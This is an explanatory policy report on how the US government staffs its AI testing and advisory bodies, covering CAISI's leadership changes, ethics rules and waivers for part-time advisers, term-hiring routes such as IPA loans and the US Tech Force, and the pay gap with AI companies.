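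The Partnership's statement that research "consistently" shows worse performance under appointees is therefore a little too strong. The part of Lewis's explanation about experience and time in the job looks stronger, and the present administration does badly on that measure. According to the Partnership for Public Service, 934 political senior executives and Schedule C appointees left government in its first 18 months, and 44.9 per cent of them had served for less than a year. About 70 per cent of people who join an administration in its first 18 months have never worked for the federal government. The Commerce Department, which is responsible for CAISI, lost 32.4 per cent of its appointees, the highest share of any cabinet department.

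### CAISSI's directors in 2026

Collin Burns became the testing centre's director in April 2026 and lasted four days. He knew frontier models at first hand from working as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House intervened to remove him, partly because of hostility towards Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the department's head, had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic.

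The Commerce Department described a much less dramatic change. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. By the department's account, Burns was still completing the hiring process when it picked someone else.

If the Post is right, the White House rejected Burns for the same experience that made him technically strong. The reported reasons do not include a conflict of interest, although it would be reasonable to object to putting a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing Anthropic's models. The usual remedy is to keep the person out of decisions about the former employer, which would have been awkward for a director whose centre tests only a handful of big developers.

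His replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, served as acting head of the department's advanced research agency, and worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Commerce said he would bring the "scientific leadership" needed to evaluate frontier models. He resigned on 20 July, about three months after his appointment.

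The administration did not say why Fall left. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. That may be true, but the department's April statement called Fall the "next Director" and gave no end date. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported the department's announcement that Raman would be acting director while he continued to run NIST. Commerce expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". On 8 November, 111 days after Fall resigned, the Associated Press reported that the centre still had none.

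Raman has the training to follow a technical argument, but he also has to run all of NIST. An acting director may put off decisions that would commit a successor, such as which kinds of tests to build over the next two years. A permanent director would also have a stronger claim to a place in White House meetings.

The White House has filled some of that gap. Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre around April, according to a Commerce official, as relayed by CNA, so joint management began at about the time Burns left. A White House official cited coordination problems with Commerce as the reason for moving CAISSI's leaders closer. Accounts differ on what followed. The Information described a plan to move three officials to the White House, while two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press mentioned only the informal reporting.

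Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and the result probably depends on whether the centre's specialists can send the president unwelcome findings in writing without anyone altering them.

### Whether a non-specialist chair is enough

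A reasonable defence of Clayton's appointment is that he does not need to be an AI specialist if specialists report to him. Ministers make decisions about nuclear weapons and vaccines without designing either. A specialist in his position might also give too much weight to the part of the problem they know best.

Some research supports dividing the work this way. In a 2006 study, George Krause, Lewis and James Douglas examined the revenue forecasts of American state governments. Forecasts are a convenient test of technical competence because anyone can later compare them with actual revenue. They were more accurate where politicians chose either the leaders or the staff and the other group was hired under merit rules. Agencies that filled both levels the same way did worse. This may be because each side checks the other. Staff who depend on the agency head for their jobs may say what the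 head wants to hear, and an agency run entirely by specialists may have nobody who questions their habits.

During the dispute over Fable and Mythos, the testing centre had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as their makers intend. Officials reportedly briefed Fall on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Yet the evaluations "seem to have had little influence over what actually happened". Transformer describes a contest among advisers and business leaders who could reach the president, in which the specialists played only a marginal part.

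The centre may have had more effect on how the dispute ended. According to Mitchell, Anthropic said the centre's researchers had tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick then lifted the controls, saying that the company had addressed the government's safety concerns. This account of the test comes from the company it vindicated, so a published report from the centre would be better evidence. Still, it suggests that officials used the specialists mainly to check a remedy after choosing the restriction.

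CAISI's specialists reportedly answer to Lutnick through Raman, and informally to the White House, where Kratsios and Cairncross were to supervise them. They do not answer to Clayton, although defenders of a non-specialist chair assume that the chair has specialists reporting to him. Clayton can ask for their findings, but he would receive a summary that other appointees had already read. He could fix much of this by asking for the full test reports and having the people who wrote them brief him in person.

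A chair without technical depth would still have a problem when specialists disagree, or when all of them overlook the same thing. Suppose one team concludes that a model cannot help an attacker, and another replies that the first team gave the model too little time. The chair may side with whoever sounds more confident or is more senior. A deputy who has designed such tests could tell him whether the objection is serious. So could an independent adviser with no stake in either team, whom the government can hire for a few days a month.

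## Part-time outside experts and former officials

Most people who know frontier AI well have ties to a developer, so it is hard to find advisers with no stake in the result. American law lets people with such ties advise the government, but it limits how many days they can work, requires most of them to report their finances and bars them from certain decisions. Congress set up this system in 1962 because the rules for full-time officials had discouraged scientists and lawyers with private jobs from helping for a few weeks a year.

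### How an outsider comes in

The main category is the special government employee, whom 18 U.S.C. 202 limits to 130 days of work in any 365. The agency estimates the days in advance. Someone whose work exceeds a good-faith estimate keeps the status until the end of that year, according to guidance from the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which interprets these rules for the executive branch. A day with a single meeting generally counts as a whole day.

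The category determines which ethics rules apply, but the agency also needs legal authority to take the person on. For paid experts and consultants, that authority is usually 5 U.S.C. 3109, which allows temporary work for up to a year, or occasional work, without the normal hiring process. Congress must have authorised the agency to use it. OPM's rules distinguish an expert, who does difficult work in a specialised field, from a consultant, who gives advice. An agency could therefore engage an expert to test an AI model and a consultant to comment on the test plan. Neither may supervise staff, make final policy decisions or cover a vacancy.

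Advisory groups come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 when the president or an agency sets them up and at least one member is from outside the federal government. Each committee needs a charter, a balanced membership and a federal official at its meetings. It must announce the meetings, normally open them to the public and make its papers available. It ends after two years unless the government renews it. Some members give their own expert judgement and are normally special government employees. Others are "representatives", who speak for an industry, a union or another interest. Conflict-of-interest rules do not apply to representatives because everyone is supposed to know which interest they represent.

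A president or cabinet secretary can also call someone informally for advice. A 1977 Justice Department opinion set the limit roughly where a friend who gives advice starts to coordinate the government's work on a subject. The friend is then probably a government employee under the law, whatever the White House calls the arrangement.

| Route | What the person discloses | What the person may see |
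|---|---|---|
| Special government employee | Usually a confidential report of assets, income and outside posts; a public one if the person has senior pay and works more than 60 days in a year | Whatever the work requires, including classified material with a clearance |
| Paid expert or consultant | The same, if the person works 130 days or fewer | The same |
| Advisory committee member | A confidential report from members who give their own judgement; usually nothing from representatives | Committee papers, most of which the public can read; classified material only with a clearance and in closed meetings |
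| Informal adviser | Nothing | Only what officials may tell any private citizen, unless the president or an agency authorises more |

Access to classified material requires a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information. A part-time adviser can meet all three requirements, but the background check may take longer than the advisory work itself.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a government employee, including a part-time one, to reveal a company's confidential information without authority, but it does not bind an informal adviser in the same way. A developer might refuse to share unpublished test results if a rival's chief executive could read them, even if the executive had promised to keep them confidential.

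### The conflict-of-interest rule

The main conflict-of-interest rule is a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, which covers both regular staff and special government employees. A breach can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was wilful. The statute could apply, for example, if a cabinet secretary asked a part-time adviser who owns $200,000 of shares in a developer whether the government should press that company to delay a new model.

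The conflict-of-interest statute covers the adviser's own financial interests and those of a spouse, minor child, business partner or employer. It also covers the interests of any organisation the adviser helps to direct and any company with which the adviser is discussing a job. An adviser who owns no shares can therefore have a conflict because of a seat on a board.

The lawyer would then look at the task, because the rule applies only to a "particular matter", one that focuses on specific parties or an identifiable group. One company's release qualifies, and so does a proposed rule for the few companies that train frontier models. A general discussion of how the country should compete in AI probably does not, so the adviser could take part whatever they owned. The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest. Delaying a flagship product would probably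 meet that test, even if the share price hardly moved.

The rule applies only if the adviser also takes part "personally and substantially". Giving advice meets this condition, even if the secretary makes the final decision.

The simplest way to resolve a conflict of interest is for the adviser to stay out of the matter (recusal), but the government then loses the adviser's knowledge, perhaps on the question where it wanted that knowledge most. The adviser can also sell the shares. A regular official who sells to remove a conflict can postpone the capital gains tax, but a special government employee cannot, so an early investor in a successful start-up could face a very large tax bill for a few weeks of service. OGE exempts small holdings, so an official may take part in a matter involving specific companies while holding up to $15,000 of their publicly traded shares.

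The remaining option is a written waiver. The official who appointed the adviser can grant one after the adviser discloses the interest, and normally consults OGE first. The official must find that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the adviser's work. The test is easier for a special government employee on an advisory committee: the need for the person's services must outweigh the potential conflict. At the White House, the president's lawyers handle waivers. Anyone may ask for a copy of a waiver, but the government can black out parts of it.

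This leaves a lot to the judgement of the official who wanted the adviser. *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (Raw Story, July 2026) described a waiver that let an SEC investigator hold stock in companies under investigation. The released document did not show the investigator's name.

### David Sacks and his waivers

David Sacks was the most prominent part-time adviser on AI. He remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded, while he was Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar". A special government employee's 130 days, spread over a year, allow two and a half days of work a week. On 26 March 2026, 14 months after Trump took office, Sacks said he had used up his time and would move to the president's science council, according to The Straits Times' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. Elizabeth Warren and other Democratic senators had asked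 him the previous September how many days he had worked. The law does not require the White House to publish the count, so outsiders could not check it.

Accounts of David Sacks's departure differ. A presidential adviser said at the time that Sacks would "always be his crypto and AI czar", according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* dates his exit from the post to May. "Czar" is an informal title, so Trump can let him keep it without any appointment. The limit on days worked applies to a rolling period, so days from early 2025 had already dropped out of the count when he left. If he serves on the council as a special government employee, his days there count too.

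The White House gave Sacks two conflict-of-interest waivers, one in March 2025 for cryptocurrency and another later that year for AI. According to the first, he and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million of holdings related to digital assets, including at least $85 million of his own. The White House justified both waivers on the grounds that he had sold or was selling the investments most likely to cause a conflict, and that the rest were too small a share of his wealth to influence him.

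The New York Times later found that David Sacks had kept more than 400 investments in cryptocurrency and AI firms while he held the post, according to Protos' *Trump crypto czar David Sacks exits role after 130 days* (2026). The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, accuses him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit. Sacks's spokeswoman called the claim of a conflict false, saying he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money. He did sell a great deal of his holdings, and the waivers made his work lawful under section 208.

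The more serious criticism is that nobody outside the White House could check the lawyers' conclusion. The waivers summarised his holdings, but his full financial report was confidential. A small share of a very large fortune can still be a lot of money, and stakes in private start-ups are hard to value. A published list of companies, with rough values and sale dates, would have answered many of the questions.

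Political Wire's *White House Trims Special Status for Private Sector Aides* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Stephen Miller, whom the Journal identifies as chief of staff, wants to wind down use of the status. Several prominent holders have left in recent weeks. Winding it down would reduce the number of officials with outside salaries, but some of them may keep advising by telephone, without having to disclose anything.

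### Evidence from drug committees

The best evidence on how financial ties affect expert advice comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs after its own reviewers have examined the data. The votes are public, as are many of the members' conflicts of interest. No comparable study measures this effect for advice on AI.

Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of 16 drug committees held between 2001 and 2004 (*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, JAMA, 2006). At 73 per cent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict, but only 1 per cent of committee members recused themselves. Of the consulting arrangements, 19 per cent were worth more than $10,000, and 30 per cent of the investments were worth more than $25,000.

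They then recounted the votes on particular drugs without the conflicted members. The margin usually became less favourable to the drug, but the majority decision never changed. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had long criticised industry influence on the FDA, so he had little reason to play down the effect. However, the recount removed only the conflicted members' own votes. If a respected cardiologist with a consulting contract persuaded three colleagues during the discussion, those three votes stayed in the total.

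Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) covers nearly 1,400 members who voted between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no financial ties, those whose only tie was to the company seeking approval had about one and a half times the odds of voting for its drug. Those who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's had almost five times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such bias. This suggests that a specialist who has consulted for several developers may be a safer choice than one who depends on a single company. However, companies may also pick advisers who already like their products, so the money may not have caused all of the difference.

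Advisers can also receive payments after a meeting, which a disclosure form completed beforehand cannot show. In 2018 the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* on 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on drugs it went on to approve. Forty of them later received more than $10,000 from the makers of those drugs or from competitors.

Congress responded to the criticism in 2007 by requiring the FDA to reduce its use of waivers each year. It removed that requirement in 2012, after complaints that the agency was struggling to fill its committees. If the FDA struggled with thousands of medical specialists to choose from, a strict rule for frontier AI would probably leave very few candidates. The FDA can also use its own reviewers when a committee member drops out, which a coordination body usually can't do.

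### Former officials and working specialists

Former officials and working specialists may both serve part-time, but they know different things. Someone like Condoleezza Rice, one of the two outside participants in the Super Intelligence Force, knows how a president reaches a decision, which department will object, and whom to call there. A working specialist knows how current models behave and how a test of them can go wrong. The former official's knowledge goes out of date slowly, but the specialist's may be out of date within a year or two of leaving the work.

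Paul Christiano was head of safety at CAISI from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026). He runs an AI safety research centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. If he advises CAISI as a special government employee, section 208 treats the foundation's financial interests as his own, so he would need a waiver to advise on a test of OpenAI's models.

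A person's ties don't reliably predict their advice. Christiano is close to a leading AI developer, yet he argues that AI development should probably slow down now. Sacks, whose money is in technology firms, wants to proceed and told CBS News that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". Officials can use disclosures to see where to be careful, but they still have to weigh the argument.

For those leaving government, 18 U.S.C. 207 limits whom they may lobby. The most important restrictions are:

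- A former employee may never contact the government on someone else's behalf, in order to influence it, about a matter involving specific parties on which they worked personally and substantially.
- For two years, the same ban covers specific matters that were under their official responsibility in their last year, even if they did no work on them.
- Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for one year. Part-time advisers escape this rule if they worked fewer than 60 days in their final year.
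- Cabinet secretaries and others at the very top may not lobby their old department, or senior officials anywhere in the executive branch, for two years.

These restrictions don't stop anyone from taking a job. In August 2026, Raw Story's *'Red flashing lights'* reported that Brittany Kelm, a senior White House energy adviser, had joined an offshore oil company as a top policy official after months of publicly promoting its pipeline. Under section 207, a person in that position can generally advise the company behind the scenes from the first day. Some presidents have added stricter pledges for their appointees, but Trump revoked Biden's on his first day back in office and did not replace it.

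The permanent ban also restricts former AI testers less than its name suggests, because it lasts only as long as the specific matter and developers replace their models every few months. A former CAISI tester who had worked on one model could not lobby for its developer about that evaluation. The next model would probably be a new matter, although an agreement covering several models might link them. The law allows former officials to give an agency purely scientific or technical information under procedures the agency accepts. A tester who joins a developer can therefore still explain to former colleagues why a test failed, though it may be hard to do so without also defending the company.

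### The science council's report on AI risk

The largest task the government has given outsiders in this field is the risk report that the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is to write for the Super Intelligence Force. Its remit also includes unspecified "other concerns", according to the White House account that NDTV carried. In November the White House said that Trump himself had commissioned the report, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The order that set up the council allows it to ask the heads of agencies for scientific and technical information, according to PC Gamer, so it could request CAISSI's test results.

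Trump named the first 13 members of PCAST in March 2026, and the council can have up to 24. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found only one university scientist among them, the physicist John Martinis, whose field is quantum computing. Almost all the others are current or former chief executives. In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists. Of the other seven, five were heads of research or chief technology officers, who are much closer to the engineering than chief executives are.

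Between one and three of the council's 13 members work for an AI developer, depending on whether Sergey Brin and Jensen Huang are counted. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which builds frontier models. Brin co-founded Google, remains one of its largest shareholders and has reportedly been working with its AI engineers again, which makes him the closest to a working specialist on the council. Huang's company, Nvidia, mainly sells chips but also releases its own models. Another four members lead or have led companies that sell computing equipment or data-centre capacity to developers: Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell, and Safra Catz and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. In all, eight of the 13 stand to gain or lose directly from rules on frontier AI. None of them works for OpenAI or Anthropic, and Trump left out OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as Fortune reported.

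The conflict rules may do little to restrain these members. An OGE exemption lets a special government employee on an advisory committee take part in a matter that affects their employer only as one of a group, such as a recommendation about all frontier developers. The exemption does not cover shares, so founders, who own a lot of them, would need a waiver or would have to keep to broad policy. Members who serve as representatives would face neither restriction. The drug studies are of limited help here because they compared members with and without conflicts, which can't show what happens when most of a committee shares an interest in lighter regulation.

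Some members may also be unable to see some of the evidence. Huang held an Energy Department clearance equivalent to top secret. The department withdrew it in mid-November, shortly after he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance*. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, but 11 days later he still had no clearance. Two sources told CBS News that this did not affect his seat on the council, so he could help write the chapters on cybersecurity and biosecurity without seeing classified tests of what the models can do.

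The council can bring in expertise its members lack. Under Biden, it set up a working group on generative AI in 2023, led by the mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene. Sacks could do the same and have the report drafted by people who have tested frontier models, including some from universities and from developers with no one on the council. The open-meetings rule could also help, because a committee normally discusses its reports in public before approving them. If the draft describes the tests in enough detail, a specialist who spots a badly chosen one can object before the report reaches the president.

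## Specialists hired or borrowed for a fixed term

Testing successive frontier models requires people who work full-time for a year or more, which an adviser limited to 130 days cannot do. The US government can borrow such people from universities and non-profit organisations, or hire them for a fixed term, usually one to four years. Most expect to return to a university, laboratory or company afterwards.

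### Loans from universities and non-profits

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (5 U.S.C. 3371 to 3376) lets federal agencies exchange staff with state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research and development centers, and some non-profits. A non-profit qualifies only if its main functions include research, advice, education or similar services to governments or universities. The borrowing agency decides whether a non-profit meets that test, according to the Office of Personnel Management.

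Companies cannot lend employees to federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). A computer science professor could spend two years at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISSI) on an IPA assignment, and so probably could a researcher at a non-profit that tests AI models. The rule excludes engineers at companies such as Google and Anthropic, who would know far more about how a frontier model behaves during training.

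An IPA agreement can run for up to two years, and the agency head can extend it by two more if the extension benefits both organisations, according to GSA. Under the rules, which OPM rewrote in plain language in *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), someone who has served four years in a row must return to their home organisation for at least 12 months before another assignment. They must also have worked there for at least 90 days before being assigned. Assignments can be part-time, which suits a professor who wants to keep teaching.

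The home organisation usually keeps paying the salary, and the two sides negotiate whether the agency repays all, some or none of it. The agency can therefore get around federal pay limits by reimbursing a university for a salary higher than it could offer its own staff.

A person on loan counts as a federal employee under the main conflict-of-interest laws, including section 208, so a borrowed professor has to stay out of particular matters that would affect the university's finances. Research grants are a common difficulty, and the IPA guide by the Partnership for Public Service (2024) covers them separately. If a developer funds the professor's laboratory, the agency's lawyers may want to keep the professor away from tests of that developer's models.

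### Exchanges with companies

Congress has allowed exchanges with companies only in narrow programmes. A 2002 law let agencies and companies swap information technology staff for three months to a year, extendable by up to another year, but the authority lapsed after five years.

The Pentagon has a broader power under 10 U.S.C. 1599g to take in a company's employee for three months to two years, renewable up to a total of four, while the company keeps paying their salary. The employee may not do inherently governmental work, meaning decisions so closely tied to public authority that outsiders may not make them. Nor may they see non-public information of commercial value to their company. The intelligence agencies run a similar exchange.

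Those limits do little harm if a company engineer is helping to modernise a logistics database, but they would cause serious problems in AI testing. An engineer on loan from one developer could not read a rival's unpublished test results, because almost anything in them would be valuable to the engineer's employer.

### Direct hire, excepted posts and DARPA

An agency can instead hire the person for a term. The usual competitive process takes about 100 days, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI. Direct-hire authority is faster and is available for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. The agency still advertises the job but does not have to score and rank applicants or give preference to veterans. *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence* (Hinton, 2025) reminded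 agencies that OPM has granted this authority across government for certain jobs in AI, cybersecurity and information technology.

Agencies can also hire more quickly through the excepted service, which covers jobs outside the normal competitive rules. One part of it, Schedule A, lets them fill certain kinds of jobs without the usual ranking of applicants.

Neither route shortens the wait for a security clearance, which LawAI estimates at two to six months or more for an average new hire. Someone on a two-year term who waits six months loses a quarter of it. Agencies can issue interim clearances so that people can start work while the checks continue, but LawAI thinks agencies use them unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate the risk that the final check will turn up a problem.

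The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, has the best-known system of fixed terms. Its roughly 100 programme managers typically stay three to five years. A special law (10 U.S.C. 4092) lets it appoint outside scientists and engineers for up to four years, with a possible extension of two. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. A manager usually arrives with a technical idea, receives a budget, pays universities and companies to work on it, and stops funding teams that miss their targets.

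Short terms suit DARPA because its programmes are supposed to end. A manager can finish one, or leave its last year to a successor, who then starts something else. Model testing has no end point. A new model's score is most useful when officials can compare it with earlier models' scores from the same test run the same way, and they lose that comparison if each new tester redesigns the test. Short terms therefore work better for inventing new tests than for running established ones.

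### A vacancy at the testing centre

NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a job notice open from 3 to 23 February, shows how the government recruits people with deep technical knowledge of AI. The job was at CAISSI, then called CAISI, and covered nearly every step of an evaluation. The person hired would develop and run tests of American and foreign AI systems, build the testing software, and help other teams study cyber, biological and chemical risks. They would also track the state of AI and explain findings to officials.

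The centre used direct hire. To qualify for the lower of the two pay bands, an applicant needed a year of specialised experience equivalent to GS-12, a fairly senior grade on the main federal pay scale. The experience had to show an understanding of machine learning or software engineering and include technical AI research or software development. The higher band required experience equivalent to GS-14, including designing research methods or systems and leading technical teams.

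Education did not count towards either band, according to NIST, so a self-taught engineer could qualify but a new doctoral graduate with no relevant work could not. The rule makes sense in a field where much of the skill comes from practice. The notice also required every applicant to show experience of four general competencies, including customer service. Screeners would read only the first two pages of a CV, so a researcher who listed ten publications before mentioning any software might have failed for that reason alone.

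The appointment could run for up to four years without a new competition. It could begin with a one-year trial period, after which the job would end unless the agency certified in writing that keeping the person advanced the public interest. The agency could weigh its own "needs and interests" as well as the person's performance. A tester who found something awkward late in the trial year would therefore depend on the agency's goodwill to keep the job. Nothing suggests that NIST has used the certification to punish anyone, but term staff have less protection under the rule in their first year than permanent specialists have after theirs.

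### The pay gap

The notice listed a salary of $121,785 to $197,200 a year. A similar CAISI job in Washington or San Francisco, which NIST (2025) advertised two months earlier, paid $120,579 to $195,200. Each maximum matches the legal ceiling on ordinary federal salaries for its year. NIST's own pay system gives it some freedom over where in the range to place a recruit, but the ceiling still applies.

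In late December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, the person in charge of checking whether its models could cause severe harm, at $555,000 plus equity. That is 2.8 times the top of the CAISI range, a difference of $357,800. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap for similar work, since the OpenAI post involves running a programme and the CAISI one may not. A closer match would be a federal senior executive in charge of a testing team, who can earn up to about $228,000. That leaves a gap of about $327,000 before equity. The difference in salary is probably smaller for junior jobs.

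Agencies can ask OPM for permission to pay more, either through special rates for an occupation or "critical pay" for individual posts. Critical pay can normally reach about $250,000, which would close less than a tenth of the pay gap between the senior executive and the OpenAI post.

The testing centre's budget also limits hiring. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The whole budget would cover only 18 salaries of $555,000 and leave nothing for computing power, so raising the pay ceiling would achieve little unless Congress also raised the budget, which several members want.

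Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, told the House science committee in July 2026 that hiring for government is difficult, and harder still for testing experts who could easily earn more at a company. He wanted an organisation that could bring in talented people "for tours of duty" to test models, and he agreed that this would take more money.

A sensible argument for a tour of duty is that many engineers would accept a pay cut for two years but not for a career, particularly if the work let them see classified information or several companies' models. LawAI similarly argues that experts usually can't get this kind of national security experience outside government. But a tour of duty only postpones the problem of the pay gap. When it ends, the tester has to choose again between government and industry, with more experience and probably a better offer from a developer.

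### The US Tech Force

The largest current experiment with fixed terms is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to modernise the government's technology. Scott Kupor, OPM's director and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, leads it. OPM planned to hire about 1,000 early-career technologists for two-year terms, mostly at grades GS-13 and GS-14, on salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000. It hoped to reach that number by the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025).

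Recruitment was much slower. In May the programme reported about 200 hires, about ten of whom had started work, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. By 18 November Kupor put the number of engineers at 500, about half the original goal, and said the programme "is going really well" (FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026)).

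Part of the delay may come from how OPM and the agencies split the work. OPM finds and tests candidates, but each agency has to choose them, run its own checks and pay them from its own budget. Kupor (2026) told agencies on 2 June, in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, that OPM had 911 qualified Tech Force candidates ready: 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts. He urged agencies to assign someone to the task and clear obstacles such as unconfirmed funding.

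The Presidential Management Fellows programme, an earlier scheme for graduates, divided the work in the same way, with OPM choosing finalists and agencies hiring them. Over the ten years before the government closed it in 2025, on average half the finalists did not get a federal job, according to LawAI. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and slow offers probably drove some candidates elsewhere.

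The government has lost more than 16,500 people in information technology jobs since Trump took office, according to OPM data that FedScoop reported in June. Five hundred Tech Force recruits equal about 3 per cent of that number. The recruits may have different skills from the people who left, and some of the lost jobs may have been unnecessary, but an agency that has just lost its experienced engineers has fewer people to show new ones how its systems work.

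Few of the recruits seem likely to test frontier models. The programme's listed projects include putting AI tools into use, building applications and updating old data systems. LawAI notes that the list omits AI evaluation and argues that adding it would help attract strong candidates. The technical interviews that OPM uses to screen software engineers are a reasonable start, since an evaluation team also needs people who can build reliable software. But building a benefits website requires different judgement from deciding whether a model failed to hack a network because it lacked the ability or because the test was flawed.

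### Managers on leave from their companies

The Tech Force had 37 partner companies by June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. They included OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI and Google's public sector business, but not Anthropic. The companies offer training, have agreed to consider former Tech Force members for jobs, and can nominate their own staff. At the Commerce Department, nominees receive direct links to custom job announcements, while other applicants go through the public Tech Force website (Commerce Department, 2026).

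OPM also wants more than 100 experienced managers from these companies to lead the younger recruits. The managers take unpaid leave, become full-time federal employees, and can return to their company jobs when the term ends. Fortune (2025) reported that they would not have to sell their shares. The first manager was due to start in early June 2026.

A federal law, 18 U.S.C. 209, makes it a crime for anyone other than the government to pay a federal employee for government work. Engineers at large technology companies usually receive part of their pay as restricted stock units, which are promised shares delivered in instalments ("vesting") as long as the employee stays at the company. If the units kept vesting during government service, they might count as illegal outside pay. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) described this problem as an "existential challenge" for recruiting from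 industry.

The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), a formal opinion of 3 March, concluded that the instalments can generally continue. OPM had asked about a hypothetical engineer whose company awarded stock units in December 2024, before anyone discussed government service, to vest quarterly over three years. If the award were 1,200 shares worth $500 each, the engineer would receive 400 shares, worth $200,000, during a year in government. That is slightly more than the highest salary in the CAISI notice.

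The payment breaks the law only if there is "an intentional, direct link" between it and the government work. The department looks at six factors, including:

- whether the agency does a lot of business with the company
- whether the employee could use the job to help the company
- whether the company would pay people on other kinds of leave in the same way.

In the Company A example, the company fixed the award before the employee joined the government, and the shares would vest on the same schedule if the employee took leave for any other reason, so they look like a reward for past work. The department advised companies to make any discretionary stock awards before they start deciding whom to nominate, because a generous award straight after a nomination would look like payment for joining the government. It also warned that problems could arise if people on government leave received better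 benefits, such as longer health insurance, than people on leave for other jobs.

The opinion covers a large, publicly traded company and does not address start-ups, so it fits Microsoft or Nvidia better than a privately held AI developer. Its reasoning is not limited to the Tech Force, so CAISI could try to hire engineers on leave from a big technology company on similar terms. The shares they continued to receive would make up some or all of their lost pay.

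Those engineers would still be subject to section 208. OPM asked the department to assume that recruits would stay out of "any matter affecting their origin company". A Microsoft manager replacing an old payroll system at another department could do the job under that restriction. But a Google engineer at CAISSI could not work on Google's models, and perhaps not on some rivals' models, since a finding that delayed a rival's product could benefit Google.

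Ethics specialists were sceptical even about the ordinary Tech Force jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, thought that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in that White House. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked why the government was replacing its own staff with people who might still be "beholden to an outside employer".

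OPM argues that few good managers would join if they had to give up shares they had already earned. That is probably right, and recruits at GS-14 without policy jobs have limited power to favour a company. But the risk of favouritism grows with a recruit's influence over judgements about industry, so a rule that is tolerable for someone rebuilding a database may be too lenient for someone who decides whether a model is dangerous.

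### Evidence on temporary staff

The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, has long used academics on IPA assignments, known as rotators, to run many of its grant programmes alongside permanent staff. In 2013 its inspector general found that 184 full-time rotators cost about $6.7 million more in one year than permanent employees doing the same jobs, or about $36,000 each. Much of the difference came from academic salaries above federal levels, along with benefits, travel and payments for lost consulting income.

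Whether $36,000 is too much depends on what NSF gets for it, and the audit did not estimate the value of the rotators' knowledge of their fields. For an AI testing centre, an extra $36,000 per person would be a small expense, given the gap with company pay. The conflicts of interest may be harder to manage. Rotators often come from universities that apply for NSF grants, and they apply for more when they return, so the agency has to keep them away from decisions about their own institutions, former students and close collaborators. NSF can do that because it has many programme officers, but a small testing centre might have only one person who understands a particular kind of attack.

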